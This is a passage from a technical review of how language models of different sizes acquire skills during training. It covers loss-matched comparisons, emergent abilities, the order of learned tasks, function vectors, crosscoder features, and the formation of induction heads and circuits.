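When the researchers plotted each group's perplexity against the model's overall perplexity on validation text, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped. The main exception was the group just described, on which the 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity kept rising while the larger models' rose and then fell along a shared curve. This exception may be exaggerated, because the researchers chose those tokens for their rising perplexity in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and some of those rises will have been due to chance.

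They also looked for text to which small models assign higher probability than large ones do. This was surprisingly hard, because larger models gave higher probabilities even to strings of random tokens and to wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. They eventually generated such text by subtracting the next-token probabilities of a 30-billion-parameter model from those of the 125-million-parameter model and picking words from what remained. The results were grammatical but made little sense. In one, the narrator wakes her husband and finds that she is still asleep.

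On text designed to separate large from small models, the smallest model improved throughout training. The 1.3-billion-parameter model improved at first and then got worse, and the larger ones mostly got worse. Xia and colleagues infer that every model goes through a stage of favouring fluent nonsense, and that the smallest never leaves it. Models of different sizes had different perplexities on this text even when their validation perplexity was equal. The choice of text makes this an extreme case, but it does establish that equal loss doesn't mean identical predictions.

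To compare skills, the researchers tested the models on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, with two solved examples before each question. Average accuracy followed nearly the same curve for every model size when plotted against validation perplexity. Smaller models did better than larger ones at equal computation, except for the very smallest, but larger models did better when the number of training tokens or steps was equal.

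Xia and colleagues conclude from these results that models of different sizes learn the same phenomena in the same order. The BIG-Bench average can't support that by itself, since models with the same average can have different skills. The researchers also plotted 18 tasks separately and saw a similar alignment, though with large fluctuations. But they didn't rank the tasks by learning time, so their best evidence for a shared order is that the tokens that stagnated in larger models include those that stagnated in smaller ones.

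### Abilities that appear at a common loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Three of them had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. On twelve tests, half in each language, checkpoints with the same loss had about the same score regardless of model size. The three models' scores mostly fell on separate curves when plotted against computation.

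Those checkpoints came from the middle of training, when the learning rate differs from its final value. Lowering the learning rate reduces the loss, so a small model near the end of its schedule may not be equivalent to a large one near the start, even at equal loss. Du and colleagues therefore also trained 28 smaller models, each with its own full schedule, on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. The scores of these finished models again fell largely on common curves.

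On eight of the tests, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, accuracy improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Two of these four, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, consist of exam questions, and the other two are the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The researchers think these four tests are harder. The format can't explain the delay, because the reading test was also multiple-choice with worked examples.

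The evidence for a common threshold is limited because only three runs crossed it. The 28 smaller models all stayed near chance on those four tests. Because the four tests have about the same threshold, the result separates them from the tests that models learn earlier but doesn't show the order in which models learn the four.

Researchers disagree about whether such abilities appear suddenly. Xia and colleagues found that performance improves smoothly during training, even on tasks where only the largest finished models do well. They agree with Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Du and colleagues reply that a smoother measure can improve without any new ability. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score (a squared error, where lower is better) of 1.5 on four-option questions. If it instead gives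 every option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, though its answers are still no better than chance. When Du and colleagues counted only improvement beyond that level, the threshold remained.

Data from other developers' models, including Pythia and Meta's first LLaMA models of different sizes, mostly fit the common curves. The one exception was the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which did worse than smaller models with the same loss during roughly the first 10% of its training. Du and colleagues read the LLaMA values off published graphs, and they suspect that smoothing in those graphs caused the discrepancy.

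### When matching by step is enough

Researchers can sometimes compare models of different sizes without matching them by loss. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues compared networks that differed only in width, the number of units per layer. They used µP, which adjusts the starting weights and learning rates so that wide and narrow networks change their internal features at a similar pace.

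On CIFAR-5m, a set of about five million artificial images, networks with at least 128 channels per layer had nearly the same loss at every step of one pass through the data. They also gave nearly the same scores to the correct labels of individual test images. Agreement on individual images is much stronger evidence of similarity than equal average loss.

In Vyas and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet and Wikipedia text, networks of different widths agreed early in training, and then the narrower ones fell behind. Wider networks agreed for longer, and they needed a width of about 4,000 to stay close throughout one pass through the Wikipedia text. Averaging the predictions of several narrow networks removed the part of the gap caused by random starting weights. But even a large group of narrow networks did worse than a single wide one, so width itself also had an effect. After many passes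 through the same training data, even the widest networks tested still differed in how well they fitted it.

Matching models by training step therefore works for networks of similar design, trained with µP on fresh data, until the narrower ones start to run out of capacity. Published model families often don't meet these conditions. The OPT models, for example, differ in depth, batch size and learning rate as well as width.

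Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a regularity that lasts for the whole of training. They trained each model for the length *T* that makes the best use of computation at its size, so larger models trained for longer. They then rescaled both axes of the loss curve:

ℓ(*x*) = (*L*(*xT*) − *L*₀) / (*L*(*T*) − *L*₀).

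Here *x* is the fraction of training completed, and *L*₀ is the estimated loss that no amount of training could remove. The scaled curves for transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights lay on top of one another. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the scaled curves of models of different sizes differed less than the unscaled curves of models of one size trained from different seeds. This held for up to the last half of training.

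Their explanation starts from a common formula for the loss of a model with *p* weights after *t* tokens, in suitable units: *L* = *L*₀ + *t*^(−μ) + *p*^(−ν). The first power falls with more training and the second with more weights. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when μ*T*^(−μ) = ν*p*^(−ν), which keeps the two terms in the same proportion at every size. Substituting this into the rescaled loss makes *p* cancel:

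ℓ(*x*) = (*rx*^(−μ) + 1) / (*r* + 1), with *r* = ν/μ.

For instance, if μ and ν are both 0.5, every model's removable loss a quarter of the way through training is 1.5 times its final value. The collapse depends on choosing the right training length. When Qiu and colleagues trained models to predict chess moves and lengthened training too quickly with model size, the curves separated.

The method itself produces part of the agreement, because dividing each curve by its own final value makes all the curves meet at the end. The division also cancels random variation that persists within a run, and the researchers say this cancellation is essential for such a close match.

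Even when their loss curves collapse, models of different sizes can learn a skill at different fractions of training. Suppose *L*₀ is 2, a small model ends at a loss of 3.0 and a large one at 2.5, and for both, the removable loss halfway through training is 1.2 times its final value. The small model's loss is then 3.2 and the large one's 2.6. If translation appears at a loss of 3.1, only the large model has learned it by the halfway point.

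### Different tokenizers and training texts

The harder tasks in the OPT study began to improve quickly when perplexity fell below 8, which is a loss of about 2.1. This is close to Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2, but the similarity may be a coincidence because the two studies used different tokenizers and training texts. Du and colleagues warn that losses aren't directly comparable in such cases.

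The tokenizer matters because loss is an average per token, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Measuring loss in bits per byte partly solves this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text. For example, a loss of 3.0 nats per token with 4-byte tokens is 1.08 bits per byte, while a loss of 3.4 with 5-byte tokens is 0.98, so the second model predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token.

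Differences in training text matter more. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test which parts of a training recipe change the relationship between loss on general text and loss on the correct answers to test questions. In each configuration, this relationship followed a smooth curve. The curve hardly moved when they changed the model's size, context length or optimiser settings, replaced a transformer with Mamba, or, in most cases, changed the tokenizer. Changing the training text moved it substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection shifted it slightly.

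One group of published models departed from the pattern despite having the same training text and architecture. These models used the same weights to read in tokens and to predict them, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest as a possible reason but did not test. Their study measured loss on the answers, not accuracy. On one science test, a Mamba model followed the curve closely but never beat chance, so the result doesn't establish that models with equal loss begin to answer correctly at the same point.

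Losses on different texts are still related in a regular way. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and Vyas (2024) paired models that had used equal computation on different datasets, some consisting entirely of code and others containing none. A simple formula predicted one model's loss from the other's. But losses can be predictably related without being equal. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), models trained only on C4, a collection of web pages, performed at chance on code and mathematics tests across a wide range of training budgets. We couldn't use such a model's loss on web pages to predict when programming ability appears, however low that loss was.

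Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this idea the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and assume that it holds as long as the training data stays the same. The relationship between loss and performance needn't be simple. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results and found that performance closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. This makes forecasting difficult but doesn't directly undermine matching models by loss, because models of every size could follow the same nonlinear curve. It is more worrying that seemingly harmless changes to the setup could alter the trend completely.

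### How much agreement the loss builds in

There is something circular about matching models by loss and then finding that they have learned the same things, because the loss is itself an average over everything they have learned. If text of kind *k* makes up a share *wₖ* of the total, and a model's average loss on it is *Lₖ*, its overall loss is Σ*wₖLₖ*. For two models with equal loss, the differences between them must satisfy

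Σ*wₖ*Δ*Lₖ* = 0,

so if one is ahead on some kinds of text, the other must be ahead elsewhere. With only two kinds, equally common, an advantage of 0.2 on one requires a disadvantage of 0.2 on the other. With a hundred kinds there is still just one equation, and most of the possible differences remain.

When models are compared at equal loss, agreement between them is more informative for skills that are rare in the text. Suppose arithmetic accounts for one token in a thousand, and learning it reduces the loss on those tokens by 3. The overall loss then falls by only 0.003, so one model could be good at arithmetic and another bad at it, with a difference in loss too small to notice. The agreement that Du and colleagues found on mathematics problems is therefore mostly a real finding. Agreement on common function words is much less informative, because those words make up a large part of the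 loss.

The comparisons between training texts are a useful control here. Models with the same loss on a common validation text differed on the tests when they had trained on different data, so equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability. Similarly, the 5-gram models in the grammar study had a different profile from GPT-2 at the same average score.

### Equal loss with different abilities

Models trained on the same text to the same loss can still differ. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Hong Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) created artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained models to fill in hidden words until the loss was very close to that minimum, and compared the models on probing tasks, such as identifying a grammatical category used to generate a sentence.

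Accuracy on these tasks kept rising after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the kind of text. In a third experiment, the researchers added a training objective designed to worsen later performance without affecting the loss. A normally trained model had a loss of 3.204 and an accuracy of 49.2% on one task, while the model trained with the added objective had a loss of 3.206 and an accuracy of 42.3%.

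Hong Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the randomness of small batches keeps moving a model towards flatter solutions after its loss has reached the minimum. A large network can compute any function that a smaller one of similar design can, so its flattest solution should be at least as flat as the smaller network's. On their measure, the sabotaged model was less than half as flat as the normal one.

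Du and colleagues reply that this objection applies to models near the lowest possible loss, whereas large language models are generally far from it. They also tested their models by prompting, with no further training on the task. Both points limit the objection, but it still applies when loss is used to measure progress late in training. Once the loss has nearly stopped falling, a long period of training covers only a tiny range of loss values, so anything the model learns in that period seems to appear at the same point.

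The result also depends on whether a test uses a model's word predictions or its internal activity. Hong Liu and colleagues considered a lookup table that gives exactly the right probabilities for every hidden word. Its loss of 3.196 is the lowest possible, yet a classifier trained on those probabilities reached only 39.7% on the task where the normal model reached 49.2%. The normal model's predictions were almost as good as the table's, so its advantage came from information in its internal activity that is hard to extract from word predictions alone.

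## The order of skills across published model families

Models with equal loss can have different abilities, but comparing the order of skills doesn't require matching models by loss. Researchers can rank the skills by when each model learns them, then correlate the rankings across models. Liu and colleagues did this with their 91 small tasks, using published checkpoints of models from several developers. Under their implicit curriculum hypothesis, models learn skills in a stable order, and simple skills come before the skills built from them. The claim about simple skills goes beyond the quantization model, a theory that usually treats a model's skills as independent.

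### The tasks and the models

The collection has 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks, which chain simple ones together. The simple tasks include copying a string of random letters, changing a letter to upper case, forming a plural, translating a word between English and French or Spanish, naming a country's capital, doing two-step arithmetic, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. An example of a composite task is turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires forming "running" and then capitalising it. The researchers built the chains themselves, so they know which simple tasks each one contains. They count an answer as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly.

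The models have between 410 million and 13 billion weights and come from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Pythia families and the LLM360 project. The two LLM360 models, Amber and Crystal, have 7 billion weights each. Amber was trained mostly on ordinary text, and Crystal on a mixture with much more code. The checkpoints cover the first trillion tokens of training, or the first 300 billion for Pythia.

They tested three predictions:

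1. A model learns a composite task no earlier than its parts.
2. The learning orders of different models correlate much more than chance would allow.
3. Tasks that a model represents similarly inside itself have similar learning curves.

### From copying to multistep reasoning

Copying came first in all the models, along with simple pronoun questions. Changing case and other simple operations on letters followed, then plurals and "-ing" forms, then tasks that require knowledge, such as translation. Multistep arithmetic, harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks came last or not at all.

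When a task counted as learned at the first checkpoint above 80% accuracy, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.81. The result depends heavily on the definition of "learned":

| A task counts as learned when accuracy | Pairs of models | Mean ρ | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first exceeds 80% | 45 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| first exceeds 50% | 36 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
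| exceeds 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 36 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| first reaches 50% of the model's own best | 36 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| first reaches 80% of the model's own best | 36 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The numbers of pairs differ because the main comparison covers ten models, but the paper's text describes nine. The tenth is a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. The mean would be similar without it, at 0.82.

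Under the main definition, the order of skills is often more similar between models of similar size than between models of the same family. OLMo-2 1B has a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia 1.4B, which had a different developer and training text, but only 0.72 with OLMo-2 13B. The lowest correlation, 0.64, is between the smallest model and the largest. A different mixture of training text seems to matter less than size. Crystal has a correlation of 0.92 with OLMo-2 7B, despite the large amount of code in Crystal's training text.

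Size also affects which tasks a model can learn at all, so these differences may be about final ability as much as order.

### How much shared failure contributes

Tying all the unlearned tasks for last place may have raised these correlations. Liu and colleagues don't state how many tasks each model failed to learn, but it was probably at least a dozen in most models. In a separate analysis, they dropped the composites whose accuracy hardly changed during training, which were the chains involving reversal. This left 26 of the 38 composites, so they dropped 12, the same as the number that end with a reversed word.

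The correlation among learned tasks depends heavily on how many tasks both models fail. Suppose two models attempt 100 tasks, fail the same ones, and have an overall correlation of 0.81 in learning order. The correlation among the tasks they learned would be about 0.72 if they failed 12 tasks, 0.46 if they failed 30, and about 0 if they failed 44.

Small models may well be near the upper end of this range. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) used the same collection to test models with 254 million weights, trained on about 100 billion tokens. It kept only the 17 tasks on which at least one of its models reached 80% accuracy. Pythia 410M is larger and was trained on three times as much text, but it probably failed many of the tasks too.

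Shared failures probably don't explain the whole correlation, though. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 50% leaves fewer tasks unlearned, so a correlation that came only from shared failures should have fallen, but it rose. Some of that rise could come from models whose failures differed at 80% but not at 50%. A better test would be the correlation across only the tasks that both models learned, which Liu and colleagues don't report.

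The same test would help settle the dispute over thresholds. The researchers attribute the low correlations under relative thresholds to weak models. The results partly support this explanation, because the lowest of these correlations are between the largest OLMo-2 model and the two smallest Pythia models, and they are not significantly different from 0.

Yet agreement also drops between strong models. The average correlation among OLMo-2 7B, OLMo-2 13B, OLMo-3 7B and Crystal is 0.90 under the strict version of the 80% rule, but 0.69 when the threshold is 80% of each model's own best score. Tasks that none of them can do may be responsible, since the learning times of such tasks under a relative threshold are mostly noise. But the drop could also mean that strong models improve on the tasks they do learn in somewhat different orders. The absolute threshold suits the question of when a skill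 becomes usable, but agreement under it doesn't establish that models progress through their skills in the same way.

### Coarse rankings and single runs

When about 100 tasks are ranked using 20 checkpoints, at least five tasks share each position on average, even before counting the unlearned ones. Some tests are also tiny. One, which asks for the value of X after some irrelevant text, has five items, so a model has to get all five right to exceed 80%.

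The rankings in the appendix contain 93 to 107 tasks per pair of models, more than the 91 in the collection. Judging by the labels on the learning curves, the extra entries include averages for whole groups of tests, such as all the pronoun tests. Including them doesn't necessarily raise or lower the correlation, but it makes the number of independent tasks look larger than it is.

Each model is also a single training run, so the differences between two models include whatever variation a new seed would cause. Evanson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.743 between seeds of one small GPT-2, lower than the 0.81 between entirely different models here. This doesn't mean seeds matter more than architecture, because Evanson and colleagues tested mostly grammar and used a relative threshold, whereas Liu and colleagues ranked tasks ranging from copying letters to three-step arithmetic. The orders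 of two models are much more likely to match when the tasks differ so widely in difficulty.

Frequency also remains a possible explanation, because the study doesn't compare when models learn each skill with how often that skill is useful in the training text.

### Do the parts come before the whole?

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, which Liu and colleagues call a weak inversion, and in 3 it emerged before both, which they call a strong inversion. The collection has only 38 composites, so the 76 cases can't each be a different composite, and the researchers don't explain what counts as a case. They said they would check every combination of composite, part and model, which would have given several hundred cases.

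If a composite and its two parts were learned in random order, the composite would come last a third of the time, or in about 25 of 76 cases. The observed count is 54, but the rule is lenient. Ties count as agreement, so a composite passes if the model learned it between the same two checkpoints as its parts. A composite also passes if the model never learns it, so the reversal chains nearly always pass.

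Exact-match scoring also delays composites. Suppose a model forms "-ing" words and capitalises words with 80% accuracy each, and its errors on the two are independent. It will get both steps right only 64% of the time, and it would need about 89% accuracy on each to get both right 80% of the time. The composite would therefore pass an 80% threshold later than its parts, even if the model needed no extra learning to combine them.

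The inversions are informative because this effect works against them. All three strong inversions involve the task of giving a first letter. One possible reason is that the example of the simple task uses a whole sentence ("the cat went up the tree"), while the composites use single words. Other chains have shortcuts. One asks the model to reverse "Afghanistan" and give the first letter of the result, which is the last letter of the original word, so a model can answer without being able to reverse anything. The researchers say that the dependencies describe how they built the tasks, not how a model performs them.

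### Predicting a skill's learning curve from inside the model

The third prediction uses function vectors. Given the prompt "run → running, eat → eating, swim →", a model has to infer the operation from the examples. Todd and colleagues (2024) found that a model compresses this information into a single vector in its internal activity, called a function vector. Adding that vector to the activity can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no examples.

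Liu and colleagues obtained a vector for each task by giving the model many such prompts, keeping those it answered correctly, and averaging its internal activity at the last position before the answer. They used all the activity at one layer for most models, but for OLMo-2 13B they used only the output of a few attention heads that strongly affected the answers.

They then held out one composite at a time and predicted its learning curve from the curves of the other tasks. At each moment *t* in training, the predicted accuracy is a weighted sum of the accuracies *aⱼ*(*t*) on the other tasks:

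*â*(*t*) = Σⱼ *wⱼ* *aⱼ*(*t*).

The weights *wⱼ* depend only on the function vectors and stay the same throughout training. They come from kernel ridge regression, with the similarity of two tasks with vectors *vᵢ* and *vⱼ* defined as exp(−‖*vᵢ* − *vⱼ*‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The weights depend on how similar the held-out task is to each of the other tasks and how similar those tasks are to one another.

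With all the other tasks available, the average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. The predictions missed the true accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points on average. For OLMo-2 7B, the predicted curve for translating a French word into English and capitalising it was almost perfect (R² = 0.99), but the prediction for the same task from English into French had an R² of only 0.51.

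When the researchers used only simple tasks for the prediction, the average error rose in every model, to between 19 and 32 points. R² changed much less, and it improved in two models. The two measures can disagree because R² here is a squared correlation, which is not affected by a curve's height. Predictions from simple tasks therefore often had the right shape but the wrong height. Liu and colleagues call this a composition bottleneck, meaning that composite tasks share something that their parts lack.

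The good results with all tasks may be due in large part to near-duplicates. With "translate from French and capitalise" held out, the remaining tasks still included "translate from French and put in lower case". Smoothed accuracy curves that rise and level off also correlate quite well with one another whatever the tasks. The average curve of the other composites would be a useful baseline, but the published results don't include one.

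The method also can't yet predict a skill that the model doesn't have, because it needs the accuracy on the other tasks at the same point in training, and it can compute a task's vector only from prompts that the model already answers correctly. It can, however, fill in a learning curve that nobody measured.

### Earlier skills at the same loss

Cheng and colleagues shifted the timing of these skills considerably with little effect on the loss. Before the usual training on web text, they trained one model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, in which each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. They trained a second model first on artificial languages of nested brackets and a third first on simple algorithms such as sorting. They trained a fourth only on web text.

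The logic model reached an average accuracy of 80% on the 17 tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model without any preparation. At the end of training, the logic and bracket models had the same perplexity, 11.074, but the logic model scored 87.4% on the tasks and the bracket model 80.3%. The logic model's advantage was especially clear on word forms, reading comprehension and composites. Such an uneven gain could also change the order in which the model learns skills. Each condition had only one full run, so some of the difference may be due to the seed.

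### Mathematical skills and the school curriculum

For mathematics, the school curriculum offers an independent idea of what the order should be. Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) based the tests in *MathCAMPS* on 44 kindergarten to grade 8 skills from the Common Core, the curriculum that most American states use. They generated problems for each skill from formal rules, had GPT-4 turn them into word problems, and then tested finished models as well as checkpoints of Pythia 12B.

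They later extended the work to checkpoints of OLMo. Ai2, which develops OLMo, reports in *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) that the model learned many of the skills in an order that correlates with the order in which schools teach them, with simple arithmetic before algebra, even though the training data was not arranged that way.

The match with the school curriculum is only approximate, at least in fully trained models. The models that Mishra and colleagues tested in 2024 solved 87% of kindergarten problems on average and 38% of those from grade 8, but they did much better on grade 6 (78%) than on grade 5 (59%). All 22 models with published scores for each grade showed this reversal, so the order of difficulty was similar across models even where it differed from the curriculum.

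A model can learn the digits of an answer in the opposite order from the one in which people calculate them. People add long numbers from the right, because each column may carry a digit to the next. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained transformers on addition and found that they learned the leftmost digit of the answer first and then worked towards the right. In multiplication by a single digit, they learned from both ends at once. One possible reason for the order in addition is that a model can often guess the first digit of a sum from the first digits of the two numbers, without working out the carries.

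### Features that appear during training

The studies above rank skills by test scores. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, looked for an order in the features inside a model instead. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to something recognisable in the text, such as a plural noun. They used a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activity at many checkpoints with one shared list of features. For a piece of text *x* at checkpoint θ, it approximates the activity as

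Σᵢ *fᵢ*(*x*) *wᵢ*(θ),

plus a constant. Here *fᵢ*(*x*) is how active feature *i* is on that text, which is the same for all checkpoints, and *wᵢ*(θ) is the feature's direction at that checkpoint. The length of *wᵢ*(θ) is close to 0 when the feature isn't present, so its growth during training gives the feature a learning time.

The researchers applied this method to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. Some features were present in the randomly initialized network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form at about step 1,000, after the models had largely learned how common single words and pairs of words are. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for repeated sequences and for wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

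The smaller model also learned the parts of a single grammatical skill in a similar order. To choose "are" in "The teachers near the desk are", it used features for plural nouns and features for the end of the phrase between the noun and the verb. It learned the plural features first.

Overall, a feature's complexity was only a weak guide to when it developed. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with the time at which each feature was strongest, which means they accounted for less than 10% of the variation. They found similar broad stages in the two Pythia models, but they didn't match individual features between the models, so they couldn't tell whether those features developed in the same order.

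Some of this internal change doesn't show up in test scores, so a learning time based on accuracy would miss it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to compare early and late checkpoints and found that features responding to particular words gave way to features for whole grammatical categories, even after accuracy had levelled off.

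## Induction heads and in-context learning across seeds and sizes

Researchers can also start with a mechanism they already understand and record when it forms in different models, whereas with crosscoders they don't know in advance which features they will find. The induction head suits this approach because it is simple to describe and forms quite suddenly.

### How an induction head works

Take the earlier example, in which a model has read "Maria Ortega" and has just reached "Maria" again, and count each word as one token. The model keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each position in the text. An attention head computes a query from the current position's vector and a key from the vector of every position so far. It then collects information mainly from the positions whose keys best match the query. An induction head depends on a second head in an earlier layer:

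1. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it. At "Ortega", it adds the information that the preceding token was "Maria".
2. The induction head computes its keys from these updated vectors. At the second "Maria", its query matches the key of a position that comes just after a "Maria", so it attends to "Ortega".
3. The induction head copies the token it attends to into the model's prediction, which raises the probability of "Ortega".

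An ordinary one-layer transformer lacks this mechanism because the key has to reflect both a token and the token before it. The mechanism works even for two tokens that never appeared together in training, so it isn't a stored table of n-grams.

To find induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence of *n* tokens twice in a row and compute each head's prefix-matching score:

score = (1/*n*) Σ *a*(*i*, *i* − *n* + 1), for *i* from *n* + 1 to 2*n*.

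Here *a*(*i*, *j*) is the share of the head's attention at position *i* that goes to position *j*. The score is 1 if, at every token of the second copy, the head attends only to whatever followed that token in the first copy.

The second measure is the gain from context, which is the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th. With a gain of 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th. The gain covers every way the whole model uses earlier text, whereas prefix matching describes a single head.

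### A sudden change in models of different sizes

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, from small attention-only models to large language models. In models with more than one layer, the gain from context rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 while induction heads were forming, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. It then stayed there for the rest of training and was about the same across many model sizes. For the large models, this window came about 1% to 2% of the way through training. One-layer models formed no induction heads and gained little from context.

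The models' predictions changed as the mechanism would suggest. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

These results show that the change happens within a common window, but not exactly when, because the window spans a factor of two and the large models had only about 15 checkpoints each. Models with equal gains can also differ in ability, since a larger model can have a lower loss on both the 50th and the 500th token.

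Induction heads and the gain in in-context learning could also appear together because both depend on something else, such as the ability to combine heads across layers. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the gain. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, removing a head after training shows only that the finished model depends on it, not that the head's formation caused in-context learning to develop.

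Olsson and colleagues therefore also changed how easily the heads could form. They let each head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

*k*ⱼ′ = *s* *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) *k*ⱼ₋₁,

where the model learns the value of *s*, between 0 and 1. This does the previous-token head's work within a single layer. One-layer models then developed the gain that they otherwise lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier. The need to build a previous-token head first therefore seems to be part of what delays induction. The evidence is weaker for large models, on which the change had less effect and for which the researchers had no removal experiments.

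### Stages in the geometry of the loss

If an induction head depends on a previous-token head, the previous-token head should form first. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, observed this order in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided its training into stages by measuring how freely the weights could change without raising the loss, rather than by testing the model's skills.

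Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of a minimum. As ε shrinks,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(*m*−1),

where *c* and *m* are constants and λ is the local learning coefficient. For a loss of *w*₁² + *w*₂², the settings within ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just *w*₁², the second weight can change freely, the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is only ½. A lower λ therefore means more freedom to change the weights.

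Hoogland and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient, λ, throughout training and divided training into five stages, with a boundary wherever the λ curve levelled off. The model learned which tokens tend to follow which in the first stage and common n-grams in the second. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, when context also began to improve the model's predictions.

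Training runs with other seeds divided into similar stages. This is evidence that the geometry of the loss changes in the same order across seeds, although similar curves don't guarantee that the same heads formed at each stage. The theory defines λ only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in mid-training hasn't reached, so the researchers rely on earlier evidence that the estimates remain meaningful during training.

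### Circuits in the Pythia models

Induction heads are also parts of larger circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that account for most of a model's performance on a task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, over the course of 300 billion tokens of training. They searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of a model's performance when all the other connections carried activity from a deliberately altered sentence.

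One of the four tasks was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the final circuit in Pythia 160M, induction heads and related heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Other heads use this information to direct attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then copy "Mary" into the prediction, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series (Friday after Thursday), emerged at about the same time. Right afterwards, the models learned to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models' improvement on the John and Mary task. Copy-suppression heads appeared over a similar period,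 but their speed and strength varied more between models.

This timing fits the PolyPythias runs, whose benchmark scores began to improve at about step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. But Pythia's checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart in this period, so only about four fall between 2 and 8 billion tokens. That is too few to determine the order of components that form at nearly the same time.

Larger models didn't always learn faster. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned the John and Mary task soonest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the same pace as the model with 160 million. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the components form no earlier in very large models, and that this limits how soon the skill can appear.

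After a circuit had formed, the heads in it continued to change, but performance remained stable. In Pythia 160M, one head began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its function late in training, just as a head in another layer took over that role.

To test whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers measured how much of the model's performance depended on each of the three steps at different checkpoints. Most scores were above 50% and varied little after the circuit had formed. Name-mover and copy-suppression heads together scored above 70%. The same steps explained much of the performance of larger models, although these also used a type of head that the 160M circuit lacked. The algorithm was therefore more stable than the set of heads that carried it out. However, with scores of 50% to 70%, other mechanisms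 may also contribute, and harder tasks may have more than one good solution.

### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much context improves a model's predictions. Many researchers use the term more narrowly for few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a few examples in its prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that different heads matter for these two abilities. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which produce the compressed task descriptions that Liu and colleagues used to predict learning curves.

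Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and took the top 2% of heads of each type, induction and function-vector. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads also tended to have fairly high induction scores, so removing the strongest induction heads could remove some of the task information too. They controlled for this by keeping the top heads of one type while removing those of the other.

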